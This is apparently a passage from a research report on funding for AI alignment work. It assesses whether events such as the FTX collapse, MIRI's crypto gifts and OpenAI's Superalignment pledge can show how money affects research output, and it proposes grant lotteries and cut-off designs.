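- **Time.** An experiment on a language model may take months and a new theory years, and researchers can keep working for a while on money they already have.

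### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange's charity for long-term causes, opened in February 2022. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. The largest grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory.

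The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their open letter, which warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. An unnamed source in Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* said that about $90 million in promised grants, across all causes, would never be paid. Some grantees also lost money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's estate can reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the filing. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) summarises a Reuters report on university researchers who were trying to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to.

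The cause of the funding loss suits a natural experiment very well, but the size of the loss is less clear. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article, reports a total of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of that was for Anthropic. The company had received the money as an investment, so FTX's creditors could recover value by selling the shares without taking money out of Anthropic's research.

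Other funders also filled some of the gap. The Alignment Research Center had received $1.25 million from FTX and decided to return it. Its statement *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that it had spent little of the money and that other supporters were happy to replace it. In the same month as the collapse, Open Philanthropy gave the centre a grant for the same amount. Open Philanthropy describes this as general support over two years, not as a replacement, but the centre ended up with roughly the budget it would have had anyway. A study that counted the centre among the organisations that lost FTX funding would expect an effect even though there was almost no loss.

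Across the whole field, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's spending on AI safety was about $7 million in 2022, according to an earlier version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and rose to about $30 million in 2023. If the whole increase was a response to FTX, it replaced about 70% of the Future Fund's $32 million. But the Future Fund had given that sum in roughly half a year. At that rate, grantees could have expected $64 million a year, and the increase would replace only about a third of that.

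The estimated effect of funding on output depends heavily on whether the loss is counted before or after other funders replace some of the money. Suppose the field produced ten fewer results after the collapse. Dividing by the gross loss of $32 million gives an estimate of 0.3 results per million dollars. If other funders replaced $23 million, the net loss was $9 million, and the estimate rises to 1.1 results per million dollars.

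The collapse also affected researchers who had never taken FTX money. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new long-term grants for about a month and raised its standards for later ones, because it expected many more good applicants. Its own assets had also fallen, partly because shares in Meta, which its main donor co-founded, had dropped. Grant-funded subfields without FTX money therefore faced tighter funding too, so they are a poor comparison group. Some people may have left research altogether. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees and eventually spent $753,162 on career transition plans for some of them.

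Company budgets protected post-training from FTX's collapse, but work on RLHF grew rapidly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy filing. A difference-in-differences estimate using post-training as the comparison group would therefore wrongly attribute other subfields' slower growth during the ChatGPT boom to FTX's collapse.

New models cause the same problem for every later funding event. GPT-4 arrived four months after FTX collapsed and gave oversight researchers a much better model to use as debater and judge, while agent foundations gained almost nothing from it. Comparing the two subfields therefore can't separate the effect of losing FTX's money from the effect of gaining GPT-4.

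### MIRI's cryptocurrency gifts

MIRI's two large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, one anonymous and one from Buterin, went in the opposite direction. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of the $15.6 million anonymous gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

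The timing of the gifts had little to do with research. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI says it has historically received substantial support from cryptocurrency donors in boom years. The choice of recipient was less accidental, since each donor had previously given MIRI about $1 million or more. The two donors gave MIRI nearly $20 million in total, about 80 times the subfield's itemised grants for 2023 and 2024.

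But the money did not lead to more research. According to MIRI (2024), its yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, before the gifts, and then fell to $5.4 million in 2022, its lowest from 2019 to 2023. MIRI had already begun scaling back its alignment research in late 2020. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves.

Much of the $20 million in gifts probably just allowed MIRI to go years without a fundraiser, so treating it all as extra funding for agent foundations would lead to the mistaken conclusion that it had bought nothing. Measuring spending instead of donations would avoid that mistake, but MIRI spent less partly because its research had gone badly, so spending depends on results in a way that the gifts did not.

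MIRI has also received new money since its move into policy. Its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI no longer works on agent foundations, so these gifts can't be used to test how funding affects that subfield.

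Cryptocurrency prices could still provide a repeated test, because they rise and fall for reasons unrelated to alignment. MIRI partly blames a falling market for its missed target in 2025. A researcher could check whether agent foundations produces more in the years after a boom. But booms also enrich other groups. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, received a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million, more than 30 times MIRI's two gifts combined.

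### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024 it dissolved the team, days after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The pledge came before the team had any results, and the team's results don't seem to be why it was dissolved. Leike said he left because he disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities.

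The event also affected subfields unevenly, since the team worked largely on scalable oversight. OpenAI's $10 million in outside grants spread the effect a little, because they funded interpretability as well as oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power the team received, which is the main difficulty. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. If the team received a quarter of the promised amount, a study that relied on the announcement would underestimate the benefit of each unit of computing power fourfold. The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because spread evenly over four years it came to 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company's total was growing quickly.

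Researchers who leave a subfield's largest employer often continue the same work elsewhere, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic. Such moves distort comparisons between companies. If five researchers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, the difference between their headcounts changes by ten, even though the field hasn't lost anyone.

Under the resource explanation, progress in scalable oversight should have slowed when a major backer left. Arb Research did count fewer people working on weak-to-strong generalisation, but that partly reflects how the reviewers drew the subfield's boundary. Work on oversight continued at other organisations, including Google DeepMind's large debate study in 2024 and the debate experiments of 2025 and 2026. Weak-to-strong generalisation had few listed outputs in 2025, but progress resumed in 2026 when Anthropic's agents took up the problem. This is only modest evidence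 against the resource explanation, because researchers elsewhere may have had growing budgets.

### New money in 2025 and 2026

Small subfields got money from two new sources in 2025: Coefficient Giving's call for technical proposals and the Alignment Project, an international fund for outside alignment research that Britain's AI Security Institute launched that year. But both funders chose areas they considered promising, and they spread their grants so widely that few areas without new money remain for comparison. The grantees have also had too little time to produce much, especially in theory.

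The increase in 2026 is larger, with total giving forecast to more than triple, according to Manifund's table of funders. Much of the growth seems to come from funders' wealth and their sense of urgency about AI, not from any subfield's results. But the increase reaches nearly every subfield at once, so it will be hard to find a comparison group unless funders publish how much each area received.

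Large grants to individual organisations are easier to trace. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters behind the organisation's 2025 commitments: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a university research centre, and a fund backed by AI companies. Having several funders protects FAR.AI if one collapses, as FTX did, but it also makes the accidental budget changes this test needs less likely. Goodfire's February 2026 funding round went almost entirely to interpretability, but its investors were betting on the company's future success, so the funding was not independent of the company's prospects.

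| Event | Cause | Size | Unevenness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX's collapse, 2022 | Good | Fair: other funders replaced part of the loss | Fair: companies escaped, but ChatGPT followed | Good |
| Gifts to MIRI, 2021 | Fair | Poor: spending fell | Good | Good |
| Superalignment pledge and its end, 2023–4 | Fair | Unknown | Good | Fair |
| Calls for proposals, 2025 | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
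| Growth in funding, 2026 | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |

None of these events is good on all four criteria. FTX's collapse is the most useful if researchers can trace individual grants, because they could then compare projects that permanently lost funding with similar ones that found new funders. But the projects that found new funders were probably better to begin with, which would bias the comparison.

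### How large a change would stand out

Even an ideal shock would be hard to detect in subfields this small. If outputs appear independently, the yearly count has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average. For a subfield averaging 10 listed outputs a year, that is √10, or about 3.2. Chance alone moves the count more than two standard deviations from the average about one year in 20, so a change would have to exceed 6.3 outputs, or roughly 60%, to stand out in a single year.

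A smaller effect would usually go unnoticed. If a cut halved the subfield's output to an average of 5 a year, the count would have to be 3 or lower to stand out, which would happen only about one year in four.

This assumes that researchers know the earlier average exactly. If they have only one earlier year, its count also varies by chance, so the standard deviation of the change is √(10 + 10), or 4.5, and the threshold rises to about 89%. Difference-in-differences adds two more counts that vary by chance, one for each year of the comparison subfield. If that subfield also averages 10, the standard deviation is √40, or 6.3, and the threshold is about 126%. Output can't fall by more than 100%, so even a cut that ended all work in the subfield would stand out only if the comparison subfield happened to grow at the same time.

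Larger subfields are easier to study because the threshold, as a share of output, is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. The table applies the same calculation to the wide counts of 2025 outputs.

| Subfield | Outputs in 2025 | Change that would stand out if the earlier average is known | Change that would stand out with one earlier year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based post-training | 43 | 30% | 43% |
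| Interpretability | 202 | 14% | 20% |
| Scalable oversight | 22 | 43% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 33% | 46% |

If output falls in proportion to funding, a 20% cut would be detectable only in a subfield with about 100 or more outputs, even if researchers know the earlier average. At 10 outputs a year, agent foundations would take ten years to produce that many, and other conditions would not stay the same for that long.

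The real variation is probably larger than these figures imply, because one team often publishes several related papers together. If papers always came in pairs, the standard deviation would be 41% higher, and the 60% threshold would rise to nearly 90%. Changes in how reviewers search, as with sparse coding, add further variation.

Chance variation in the number of new safety groups can easily look like the effect of a funding shock. Of the technical groups on a list compiled in 2025, 14 started in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The dip came the year after FTX collapsed, when a loss of funding should show up. But the difference between 14 and 10 has a standard deviation of about √24, or 4.9, so chance could easily produce a drop of four.

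### Designs that funders could choose

Funders could make some of their decisions about who gets money in ways that show what effect the money has, without waiting for another bankruptcy.

The easiest approach is to compare applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. If a funder scores proposals out of 100 and pays for those above 70, a proposal with 71 is probably about as good as one with 69. Any large difference between the two groups' later results therefore probably comes from the grant. The funder only has to keep the scores and follow up both rejected and successful applicants. The Future Fund's open call received over 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, so a similar programme could have many applicants near the cut-off.

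In 2011, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this design to study grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They found that a standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attributed this small effect to rejected applicants often finding money elsewhere, as the Alignment Research Center did after FTX. The design therefore measures the effect of one funder's decision, which may be much smaller than the effect of having no money at all.

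Cut-offs work less well if staff adjust scores to get favourite proposals funded. Funders can avoid this by accepting the clearly strong proposals, rejecting the clearly weak ones, and drawing lots among the rest. Drawing lots sacrifices little when reviewers can't tell which of the remaining proposals are better, as seems likely for much of agent foundations. The Future Fund did a little of this. It gave more than 100 outside grantmakers budgets of their own, let more than 60 others recommend grants without one, and partly randomised who was in which programme. That trial was due to end in September 2022, weeks before the fund collapsed. It could have shown which way of choosing grants works better, but not how much the grants achieved.

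A lottery that tested funding and checkability together would have to be fairly large. A study needs about 64 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between funded and unfunded projects. Testing whether the effect of funding differs by that much between an easily checked area and a hard-to-check one takes four groups of about 128, or 512 projects, half of them funded. At $25,000 each, the Long-Term Future Fund's median grant, the 256 grants would cost $6.4 million, less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. Agent foundations could not supply the 256 projects needed for the hard-to-check area, so the study would have to include other theoretical work.

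AI research agents offer another way to hold budgets equal across subfields. Someone could choose ten open problems from each of the four subfields and assign a team of agents to each problem. In each subfield, five teams would get the budget of the 2026 weak-to-strong project, about $18,000 for 800 hours, and the other five would get twice that. The total would be about $1.1 million. If doubling the budget helped much more in post-training than in agent foundations, that would suggest money buys progress mainly where results are easy to check. If it helped about equally everywhere, a shortage of labour would better explain why some subfields are slower.

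Replacement funding would not affect this experiment, since nobody else would be paying the agents, and every team could use the same model. The results would be harder to judge. Post-training teams could aim for a score, but outside experts would have to grade the agent foundations work without knowing how much each team had spent, and they might disagree about what counted as progress. The agents could also be worse at agent foundations simply because developers train them mostly on tasks with clear answers. Researchers could reduce this effect by repeating the experiment with human teams on a few of the same problems, though 800 hours at the $150 an hour that Anthropic's study offered would cost $120,000 per problem.
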